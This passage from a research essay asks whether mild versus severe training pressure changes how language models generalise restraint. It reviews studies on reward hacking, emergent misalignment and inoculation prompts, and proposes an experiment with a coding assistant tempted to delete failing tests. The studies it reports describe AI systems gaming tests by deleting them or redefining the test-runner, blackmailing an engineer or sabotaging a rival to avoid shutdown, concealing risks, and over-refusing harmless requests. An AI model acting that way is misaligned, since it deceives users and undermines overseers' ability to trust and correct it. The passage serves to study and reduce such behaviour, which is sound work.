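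This sweep varies the weight of a penalty for drifting from the original model, rather than for producing a forbidden output. It is still relevant to pressure, because a larger λ leaves less net pressure to adopt the harmful answers. Models that adopted the answers under weaker pressure generalised them much less, even relative to how much of the narrow behaviour they learned. If insufficient justification had a counterpart here, they should have generalised them more.

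This is weak evidence, for three reasons. The toy experiment was informative because compliance was equal, but here the models had not learned the harmful answers equally well. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, so a moderate improvement in every answer could raise most of them above that threshold. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

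*Don't Inoculate Everything* comes closer to separating the strength of training from the number of examples. Repeating an example five times has much the same effect as multiplying its weight in the loss by five. When the researchers repeated a fixed set of clean examples until its share of training rose from 5% to 25%, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts. This worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. Heavier training on the same examples therefore spread the restraint further, although going beyond 25% brought no consistent improvement. But the total amount of training stayed fixed, so the share of bad examples fell from 95% to 75%, and the model learned by imitating good answers, without any penalty.

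In both studies, the heavier setting produced wider restraint, the opposite of what the analogy with mild threats would suggest. But neither study isolates the effect of penalty size, which would require changing only the penalty on a forbidden output while keeping the examples and the final rate of compliance the same.

### Restraint that spreads too far

Wider avoidance isn't always better. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that look similar, which is called over-refusal. If a user asks our coding assistant to delete a test for a feature that no longer exists, it should delete the test. An assistant that refuses has learned a broader avoidance than the developers intended, but it would still get a perfect score on an evaluation that counts only forbidden deletions.

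Kaczér and colleagues found a related problem when choosing their harmless examples. Many of the examples that best distinguished well-behaved models from misaligned ones were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. Filtering out answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning reduced incoherent answers by two to four percentage points, with the same amount of added data. So the kind of safety example can affect the side effects. The researchers didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so this is only indirect evidence about over-refusal.

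### Distance from the starting model

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict the extent of this damage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then measured its performance on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

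The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor, explaining between 34% and 58% in the small network.

Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning because the model learned from its own outputs, which kept it close to where it started. Penalties for wrong answers didn't account for the advantage. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, which also uses the wrong ones, while a method that learned from good and bad answers written by others did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small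 network supervised labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and greater distance didn't always mean more forgetting.

Forgetting how to answer benchmark questions is different from avoiding a forbidden behaviour in new places, but if side effects depend mainly on how far a model has moved, penalty size should affect them only through that distance. Suppose the runs with penalties of 0.5 and 5 both stop when the assistant deletes tests in 2% of tasks, and the same honest repairs have replaced the deletions in both. The two models are then equally far from the original on those tasks, so the rule predicts the same amount of forgetting.

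If training continues, the divergence can keep growing even when further improvement is too small to notice. For an assistant that originally deleted tests half the time, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 3.5 to the divergence, compared with about 2.8 for the earlier fall from one half to one in a thousand. Two models that both seem to comply perfectly could therefore differ greatly on this measure, and an experimenter would have to compare the probabilities they give to the forbidden output to detect the difference.

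## Models that put reasons for their behaviour into words

The update rule has no step that explains behaviour, but trained models can describe their own habits, change a stated opinion after writing an essay, and give a reason before they act. So anyone who wants to rule out self-attribution has to consider the model as well as the rule.

In Bem's theory, a child's conclusion about itself depends on how much outside pressure there was, and that conclusion changes what the child does next. A model's description of itself would need both features to count as a counterpart.

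### Describing a habit that training never named

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples that always choose a 50% chance of a larger sum over a guaranteed smaller one. When they then ask the model whether it prefers risk or safety, with no examples in the prompt, it answers "risk". Betley and colleagues reported results of this kind in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Researchers call a model's ability to accurately describe its learned behaviour, without being trained to describe it, behavioural self-awareness.

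In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused three of that study's tests to find out what changes inside the model. Besides using the gambles, they trained models to write insecure code and to play a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "How secure is the code you write?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?"

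In one version, they trained the smallest possible adapter of its type, attached to a single layer of the network. Apart from a constant, it changes the layer's output by

(a · x) × b

where x is the layer's input, a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and a · x is a single number. The change therefore always lies along b, and the input affects only its size and sign. In another version, they fitted one fixed vector to make the training answers more probable, and added it to the model's activations. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

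| What training added | Gambles | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Smallest adapter, best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One fixed vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The researchers fitted the vector only to the behaviour, yet it also made the model describe itself accurately. The simplest explanation is that one internal change, such as a stronger preference for risk, produces both the gambles and the word "risk". In that case, the description could be accurate without influencing the next gamble, and the model would not have needed to infer it from its past choices.

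The vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vectors for one task to the other, only 10% to 22% of answers were self-aware. They suggest that models may adopt separate self-aware personas rather than develop a unified awareness. This goes beyond their evidence, because the fine-tuning only had to change a habit. The original model might already have been able to report its habits, using weights that neither vector affects.

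*Looking Inward* (2024) provides better evidence that models have some information about themselves. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a related finding by Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) that models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful fine-tuning and less harmful after further training had repaired them.

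However, this kind of self-knowledge is almost the opposite of what Bem described. The child in his account has no inside information, so the severity of the threat affects what the child concludes. A model that can predict its own choices better than other models can, perhaps by running much the same computation it uses to choose, doesn't need to take outside pressure into account. We can't tell from these experiments whether it would, because none of them varied the pressure under which a model learned its habit.

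### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The psychologists Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) did vary the pressure within a conversation. Their paper, *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the essay-writing experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of 150 conversations, the model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It was then told to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to answer four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. Its ratings still moved about one standard deviation toward the essay's position.

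This could happen simply because a language model produces text that fits what came before, so a page of praise makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect" and reason that it shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice.

They therefore ran 900 more conversations. In half, they told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they ordered it to write one. The table gives the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

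| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, choice | Distance from control, no choice | Distance from control, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice made the essays' effect about a third larger in both directions, and both differences were statistically significant. To check whether the model had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for the essays' quality and positivity barely changed the result. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they left open how closely the mechanism resembles ours.

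Cummins and colleagues reject this interpretation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme and unintuitive effects on a model's answers, and that such effects don't require anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues say in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they never claimed the model was sentient, and they present new data that they believe invalidate the criticism.

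The critics have a good case against the original experiment. The two prompts differed in more than the offer of a choice, since one also told the model which essay the researchers needed and why. About three-quarters of the shift appeared even when the model had no choice of essay, and momentum explains that part well enough. The replication across 39 laboratories found no effect of choice in people, so if GPT-4o does respond to choice, it isn't clearly copying a human process. It may be reproducing a pattern from the many textbooks that describe the classic result, although nobody has tested this.

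Lehr and colleagues also stress that the effects are much larger in GPT-4o than in people. But the standard measure of effect size divides the difference between groups by the variation within them, and repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from different people. A large effect size may therefore reflect how consistent GPT-4o is as much as how far its opinion moved.

A more basic limitation of the comparison with training is that the model's weights don't change. The essay affects the ratings only because it is still in the model's input, so the effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Freedman's boys were still avoiding the toy weeks after the mild threat, but GPT-4o could show no such lasting effect unless someone trained it on the conversations.

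### How a reason could get into the weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own words, because a reward reinforces the reasoning trace along with the action. If the scoring procedure checks only whether a coding assistant kept the tests, it will reward the reasons "I was told to leave them" and "deleting them would hide a fault from the user" equally.

This could make the severity of a stated threat matter in a way the earlier equation leaves out. Suppose the assistant deletes tests half the time, whether the prompt contains a polite request or a threat of shutdown. When it leaves the tests alone, it usually mentions the user if the prompt contained the request, and the instruction if it contained the threat.

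| What the assistant does | Request, before training | Request, after training | Threat, before training | Threat, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tests, mentioning the user | 40% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Keeps the tests, mentioning the instruction | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Deletes the tests | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Both kinds of honest output earn the same reward, so the exact solution for regularised training leaves their ratio unchanged. (The table rounds the remaining deletions to zero.) Both models now comply fully and have the same reward history.

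The developers then remove the request and the threat. Suppose each model still thinks of the user as often as before and always keeps the tests when it does. In the remaining tasks, it has no instruction to mention and goes back to deleting tests half the time. The model trained with the request then keeps the tests in 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% of tasks, and the model trained with the threat keeps them in 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%.

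These numbers are invented, and a real threat might not produce such different reasons. But the example has the main features of insufficient justification. The two models comply equally often under both kinds of pressure, and the restraint learned under the milder one lasts better. The trace corresponds to the child's explanation in the theory.

The size of the training penalty doesn't change this, because a penalty of either 0.5 or 5 applies equally to both reasons. If every answer already complies, GRPO reinforces neither reason.

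### Training on good acts with bad reasons

The forum post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment that used a form of recontextualization, in which a model produces answers under one prompt and is trained on them under another. The researchers removed every answer that cheated, but the reasoning in the remaining answers discussed cheating more than usual. The model cheated more after training on these honest answers.

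The error formula for supervised training suggests why. If the model was already likely to give the honest answers, it had little to learn from them, while the unusual reasoning produced a larger error. Training would then mostly have changed how the model reasoned.

However, few of the traces contained an open plan to cheat. In a later analysis of the same data, half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. One of the researchers read ten traces and thought seven looked fairly innocent. Training on the traces may therefore have taught a way of approaching the task rather than a stated reason.

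Dubiński and colleagues tested reasoning traces that gave an innocent reason for a bad act, using a version of their trivia experiment. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had written under an inoculation prompt, which described answering wrongly as a kind of game. In some runs, they included Qwen's reasoning, such as a remark that the user wants an incorrect answer. They then restored the inoculation prompt, switched reasoning off, and measured misalignment on unrelated questions.

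| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the trace emptied | 6.3% |
| Answers with the full trace | 3.1% |

The full traces reduced conditional misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it puts the bad answer in an innocent context. But about four-fifths of the improvement remained when the traces were emptied, so the words account for only 3.2 of the 15.3 points. The rest may come from the empty markers left in the data, or from differences between answers written with and without reasoning. The effect was weaker when they trained Qwen3-32B.

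The credit-assignment explanation could account for even those 3.2 points without the model accepting an excuse. It requires only that the wrong answer be predictable, which it is when the trace includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer.

### Training on good acts with good reasons

Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on good acts changed its behaviour far more when the training data also explained those acts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival AI or blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.

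They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, which they removed before training. The assistant still resisted, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values in its reply. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The reasons were part of the reply because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning trace.

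This is good evidence that the words around an act affect what a model learns from it. It doesn't show that the type of reason matters, because Kutasov and colleagues report no dataset in which the assistant resists only because someone has threatened it. The extra instructions may also have improved the replies in other ways.

Self-attribution has a hard time explaining why their most efficient dataset worked. In that dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the assistant resisting temptation. The assistant giving advice had no temptation of its own to resist, so it had no restraint from which to infer an attitude. The ethical reasoning seems to have carried over directly.

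In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a small Llama model different reasons for the same behaviour, then trained both on that behaviour. They trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first model came to favour cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American opinions on politics and culture.

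Here the same behaviour led to different general dispositions depending on the explanation available for it, much as Lepper thought had happened with the children in his honesty experiment. But the documents supplied the explanation, and nobody varied the pressure. Models trained on the documents and ordinary instructions, without the cheese conversations, also shifted somewhat, so part of the effect didn't depend on the model's behaviour.

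The same method helped with temptations like those in the Anthropic scenarios. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time before training and 5% after training on both the documents and examples of good conduct. Training on examples that included reasoning traces, without the documents, reduced the rate only to 48%. But in the newer Qwen3-32B, that simpler method worked as well when given enough examples.

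### Anthropic's worry about narrow rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants them to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. They worry that the model would conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about people's needs, and would then act that way in other situations.

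This is very close to self-attribution, since the model would infer its character from its own obedience and then act on that inference. However, this is a developer's hypothesis, which the document calls Anthropic's "present understanding", and no experiment is given to support this example. Studies of emergent misalignment show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that a model's conclusion about itself produces them.

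The hypothesis also doesn't support using lighter pressure. The model in the example draws a bad conclusion because the rule makes little sense in some cases where it applies. Anthropic's remedy is to explain its rules, and *Claude's new constitution* argues that understanding the reasons will help models apply broad principles in new situations. A good explanation gives the model more justification for obeying, but that justification still applies when nobody is enforcing the rule.

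Li and colleagues tested part of this idea. They wrote three sets of guidelines with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour.

They also looked for reasoning in which a model twisted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this occurred 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. Because the subrules, which are more detailed instructions, also lowered the rate, some of the explanations' benefit may come from telling the model more clearly what to do.

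### Whether the stated reason does any work

One objection is that the reasons models write have little to do with why they act. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gives this some support, with evidence that a reasoning trace can contain considerations the model doesn't act on. When GPT-4o reasoned before replying, it often invoked values such as power, achievement and stimulation but then took no stance on them in its reply. Security and concern for others carried over into the reply more often.

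A model's stated reasons and its behaviour can also change together without one causing the other. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on examples of people breaking social norms. Before this training, a Llama model favoured disclosing financial and security risks. Afterwards it chose to conceal them, and its stated reasons shifted from honesty to self-interest. But the training data contained self-interested reasons, so the model could have learned to imitate the reasons and the behaviour separately.

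This reply is strong against treating a trace as a report of the model's motives, but weaker against the training route. That route only requires the reason to become more likely and then influence what the model does later, even if the reason didn't cause the rewarded act. If the written reasons had no influence in the invented example, the 90% and 60% figures would be the same. Whether real traces have enough influence probably varies between models and tasks.

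Anthropic's results suggest that the words matter to some extent, since transcripts with ethical explanations taught the model much more than transcripts that mainly showed the same restraint. The explanations may have worked by strengthening features of the network that also affect the model's actions when it writes no explanation, rather than by giving it a reason to consult.

### Pride in following a norm

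Steven Byrnes doubts that people become attached to norms by explaining their own behaviour. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes the attachment to an innate brain signal that he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Byrnes argues that the signal also responds when they only imagine what others would think, so they can take pride in keeping to a norm when nobody is watching.

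On this account, a child alone with a forbidden toy might feel good about pleasing the experimenter, and later about being an honest person. The child's conclusion about itself would matter because the child already cares about being someone others approve of. A machine that reached the same conclusion but didn't care about approval might have no motive to live up to it.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button after seeing it follow a rule. He expects the robot to develop a desire for someone to notice it following rules, rather than pride in following them. An ordinary reward depends on what the robot does and what the owner sees, while Approval Reward also depends on what a person is thinking. A developer could score a model's reasoning traces as well as its actions, but this might teach the model to write reasons that please the grader.

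His argument is theoretical. The brain circuit he proposes is a hypothesis, and he hasn't tested the robot example. In the discussion below the essay, he says he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI, though he can't prove it wouldn't.

Byrnes expects agents built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack such a motive unless their designers add it, but he thinks language models show some of the corresponding behaviour because they learned to imitate people. He takes no position on whether that behaviour is genuine and stable. If it is, a language model could show something like pride in a norm without having the innate signal, and that pride would more likely come from the human text in its training data than from the size of any training penalty.

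## Experiments that would decide the question

No published study seems to have trained language models to show restraint under pressures of different strengths, brought them to the same level of compliance, and then tested them without the pressure. But researchers have developed most parts of this experiment separately, and one study comes fairly close to it with respect to penalty size.

### The nearest study

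Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole. A correct program earned 3 points, but the model could get the same 3 points by redefining the function that ran the tests. A monitor flagged suspected cheating, and each flag carried a penalty of half, one or two times the reward for a correct program, depending on the run. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

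The light penalties didn't stop the cheating. The correlation between cheating and the penalty's size relative to the other rewards was −0.65, so heavier penalties generally worked better. But when the researchers used the heaviest penalty and scaled it to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

This is not quite evidence against insufficient justification. Under the half-size penalty, a cheating program still kept 1.5 of its 3 points when the monitor caught it, so the model unsurprisingly kept cheating. Wong and colleagues wanted to know which penalties stop cheating, whereas the forbidden-toy question is what remains after two different pressures have stopped the behavior.

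### Twelve versions of the coding assistant

The missing experiment can use our coding assistant, which is tempted to delete failing tests. Three things vary independently:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Penalty for deleting a test | 2 points or 10 points |
| Statement in the training prompt | Irrelevant sentence, mild warning or severe threat |
| Reasoning before acting | On or off |

The design has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 arms. The mild warning might be that the developers would be annoyed if the assistant changed the tests, and the severe threat might be that they would shut it down for good. Neither mentions points, so the penalty size doesn't appear in the model's prompt.

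If passing the tests earns 1 point, these penalties leave a deletion at −1 or −9, both worse than an honest failure. The developers can detect deletions by comparing the test files before and after, so they don't need a fallible monitor.

The starting model has to delete tests fairly often, or the penalty will rarely apply. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a penalty of −1 for invalid outputs with no penalty, keeping everything else the same. For a Llama model that already produced few invalid outputs, the penalty made no significant difference. For a Qwen model, removing the penalty lowered the score for correct syntax from 0.888 to 0.750.

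Every arm also has to keep the reward for working programs. In *RLVP* (2026), models trained on a penalty alone stopped completing tasks on every seed. An assistant that does nothing never deletes a test, so the absence of deletions would not be evidence of restraint.

Before training, the experimenters should check that the severe threat is the stronger pressure on this model. Riché and colleagues ran a similar check on their inoculation prompts, measuring how strongly each one brought out the unwanted trait and whether it also changed the wanted one. If the assistant deletes tests in 60% of tasks after an irrelevant sentence, 45% after the mild warning and 20% after the severe threat, then the severe threat is the stronger pressure, and the assistant still has something to learn in all three arms.

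### Matching compliance

Training in each arm should continue until the assistant deletes tests in 2% of new coding tasks, with that arm's kind of statement still in the prompt. About 750 tasks per run are enough to measure a 2% rate to within one percentage point. The assistant must also still solve as many problems as it did at the start, which rules out runs where it complies by giving up on the problems.

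The experimenters should match the probability that each model gives to deleting tests as well as the number of deletions, because counts barely distinguish models that delete tests very rarely. Suppose one model deletes tests with a probability of one in a thousand and another with a probability of one in a million. In 750 tasks, the first would delete tests less than once on average and the second almost never. But the score for deletion is lower than the score for leaving the tests alone by 6.9 in the first model and 13.8 in the second. If the experimenters later train both models to delete tests, each example shifts this gap by about the same amount while deletion remains unlikely, so the second model needs roughly twice as many examples to reach even odds. Its restraint would look more durable only because its earlier training had gone further.

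Some runs will never reach 2%, and dropping them could create a difference between the arms. If the light penalty fails in half of its runs, the remaining runs may be those in which the model's tendency toward deletion was weakest. One remedy is to choose penalties in a pilot study so that nearly every run reaches 2%. Another is to train the arms in sets of twelve runs that share a seed and a data order. If one run in a set fails, the experimenters report the failure and analyse the results with and without the whole set.

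### The other controls

The control arm gets irrelevant sentences of the same length as the threats, rather than an empty prompt, because removing even an irrelevant sentence can hide a learned behaviour. These sentences are easy to produce in bulk. *Don't Inoculate Everything* used a model to write 1,200 short unrelated statements, removed duplicates and kept 1,000.

The warnings and threats need as many rephrasings, so that restraint doesn't become tied to a single wording.

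Penalty normalisation has to be off in every arm, because it can cancel the difference between a 2-point and a 10-point penalty. The Adam update rule may still remove much of that difference, so the experimenters should record how far the weights move at each step. An extra arm could combine the light penalty with a higher learning rate. If that arm gave the same result as the heavy penalty, step size would explain the effect.

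The arms should also end up equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence on the coding tasks, since models that have moved further tend to lose more of their other abilities. The better way to match them is to use the same weak KL penalty in every arm, save many checkpoints, and compare those that match on both compliance and distance. A strong KL penalty would interfere with compliance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a KL penalty forces a trade-off between the total return and the rate of bad outputs. In its experiments, a coefficient of 10 made a visible difference, while 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no KL penalty.

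If a heavy penalty changes generalisation by moving the model further, matching the distance will hide a real effect. The experimenters should therefore report the comparison with and without this control.

### Three tests after the pressure is gone

Each trained model first gets new coding tasks without any warning or threat, just as Freedman's boys later met the toy again without one. The main test should use ordinary assistant prompts and unfamiliar, irrelevant sentences. It shouldn't use a reassurance such as "nobody will shut you down", because that shares too many words with the threat.

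Reassurances are still worth testing separately. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of rewarding misbehaviour in reinforcement learning, has useful prompts for this. In the training version, a user says he is John, a grader who gives low scores to hedging and partial answers. One variant paraphrases this message, another attributes the same words to a grader named Maria, and a third has John add that he is off duty and that the conversation isn't being scored. Similar variations on the shutdown threat would show whether restraint depends on the wording, the speaker or the belief that the threat is in force.

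The second test uses different contexts, such as a spreadsheet with built-in checks, an expense system with spending limits, or a laboratory log with an awkward result. The baseline is the starting model's rate of misbehaviour in each context. Some tasks should require a legitimate deletion, to detect assistants that have become too cautious.

An assistant might also have become more likely to write "I'll leave that alone" whatever it reads. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in models trained on reactions to mild and severe situations. The paper scored each reply in its situation and again after the neutral prompt "Say something.", then subtracted the second score from the first. The difference is the part of the change that is specific to the situation.

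Finally, the experimenters train each model to do the forbidden thing and record how quickly its restraint breaks down. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They taught models to follow planted hints to wrong answers, suppressed the habit in several ways, and then retrained the models on either the original bad examples or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In Qwen3-4B, their own method cut the rate of hint-following to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on the bad examples. A low rate of misbehavior just after training therefore does not reliably predict how long a model's restraint will last.

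Retraining should use the same written examples of test deletion in every arm. With reinforcement learning, a model that almost never deletes tests would almost never be rewarded for deleting one, so its low deletion rate could seem permanent.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, propose a related experiment in which a language model learns a rule of conduct and then trains in an environment that rewards only finishing the task. They would record both the first violation and the point at which the model's general tendency reverses. These can be far apart. In their idealised learner, which keeps count of its past experience, a tendency formed by n observations takes about n contrary ones to reverse, but the median time to the first violation is only

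√(2n × ln 2)

For n = 100, the first violation comes after about 12 contrary observations, while a reversal takes 100. An experimenter who recorded only the first violation could miss a large difference in durability.

Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small networks also show why every arm's retraining should leave out its old training data. The networks first learned the rule by predicting which action the environment would reward, and were then exposed to the task-only environment. A network that kept replaying its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 exposures per situation, while networks without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 exposures.

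### What each account predicts

The table compares four accounts of what remains once the warnings and threats are gone. A "gap" is a difference in restraint between the mild and severe arms.

| Account | Penalty of 2 or 10, nothing stated | Mild or severe statement, same penalty | Reasoning on or off | Written reasons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | No difference | No gap | Still no gap | Still no gap |
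| Cue competition | No difference | More restraint after the mild warning | Similar gap | Little change |
| Pure size effect | A difference in either direction | No gap | Still no gap | Still no gap |
| Self-explanation | No difference | More restraint after the mild warning | Larger gap with reasoning | Gap follows the reasons |

Under the deletion rates assumed above, the assistant leaves the tests alone before training 40% of the time with no warning, 55% with the mild warning and 80% with the severe threat. If training raises the rate to 98% in both conditions and k = 0.8, the equation for inoculation prompts gives a rough forecast for cue competition. The assistant would leave the tests alone 74% of the time once the mild warning is removed (0.4 + 0.8 × 0.43) and 54% once the severe threat is removed (0.4 + 0.8 × 0.18). The equation comes from supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement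 learning may not produce a gap of 20 points.

Cue competition and self-explanation both predict that the mild warning works better, so the main design doesn't separate them well. To tell them apart, experimenters could also look for a polite request and a shutdown threat that reduce deletions by the same amount before training. Cue competition would then predict the same result from training with either prompt, because both leave the same amount to learn. Self-explanation could still predict a difference, because a threat is a better excuse for obeying than a request. This comparison is also closer to the child studies, in which both warnings worked from the start.

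### Editing the reasons

To test self-explanation directly, the experimenters collect reasoning traces from runs in which the assistant left the tests alone. They write two versions of each trace. In one, the assistant keeps the tests because deleting them would hide a fault from the user, and in the other because deleting them would get it shut down. They then fine-tune new copies of the starting model on each version, keeping the prompts and final answers the same. If the stated reasons cause the effect, the copies trained on the reason about the user should leave the tests alone more often than the other copies when there is no threat of shutdown, even if their training prompts contained that threat.

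The edited reason has to explain the action. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, Li and colleagues found that putting a value and a behaviour in the same training data wasn't enough; the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. The experiment would therefore be weak if the trace mentioned the user and then left the tests alone without connecting the two.

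Editing also makes text less like what the model would have written, which increases the training error. A third set of traces should therefore keep the original reason but reword it. A fourth could give a reason unrelated to the assistant's motives, such as a note that the test folder is read-only, because any text in a trace helps predict the action that follows. If this reason works as well as concern for the user, there is little need to assume that the assistant has drawn a conclusion about itself.

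The instructions for the reasoning arms should ask the assistant only to think before acting. If they also tell it to infer its character from its behaviour, it may show self-attribution only because it was asked to. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) illustrates this risk. It put simulated people built from language models through classic experiments, including the one with the bored students. Some of these simulated people were designed around particular theories of attitude change. A minimal version without such a theory showed no attitude change in any condition.

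Experimenters also need to check that the model in the reasoning arm still produces valid reasoning traces after training, because an arm with empty or garbled traces no longer tests the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can destroy a model's ability to produce valid traces, and that higher learning rates generally make this happen faster.

### How many training runs

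Suppose the assistant deletes tests in 30% of tasks after training in one arm and 40% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials needed in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The unit of analysis is the training run, because two runs with identical settings can turn out differently because of their seeds. Giving one trained model 353 tasks would measure that run more precisely, but it would still be only one independent trial of the training method.

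How much this matters depends on the correlation between results from the same run, written ρ. If each run gets m tasks, the number of runs needed in each arm is

353 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

| Correlation within a run (ρ) | Runs per arm with 100 tasks each | Runs per arm with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 73 | 71 |
| 1 | 353 | 353 |

If ρ is 0.05, the true deletion rates of runs in the same arm have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and if it is 0.2, about 21 points. If ρ is 1, every run either always deletes tests or never does. A pilot study would have to estimate ρ, because the number of runs needed depends heavily on it. With 21 runs in each of 12 arms, the experiment would need 252 runs.

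Wong and colleagues used ten runs per arm, which is more than most experiments of this kind use but enough to detect only large effects when the outcome of each run is success or failure. On Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the difference between 2 failures out of 10 and 8 out of 10 is significant, but the difference between 3 and 8 is not.

The factorial design saves some runs because every run contributes to the comparison of light and heavy penalties. But self-explanation predicts that reasoning changes the gap between their effects, and detecting a change in a gap takes about four times as many runs as detecting an overall difference of the same size.

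The objector needs an even larger experiment. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so the objector should state beforehand how small a difference would count as none. For an 80% chance of showing that two rates near 35% differ by less than five points, each arm needs about 1,560 independent trials, or at least 78 runs when ρ is 0.05.

### Results that would count against each side

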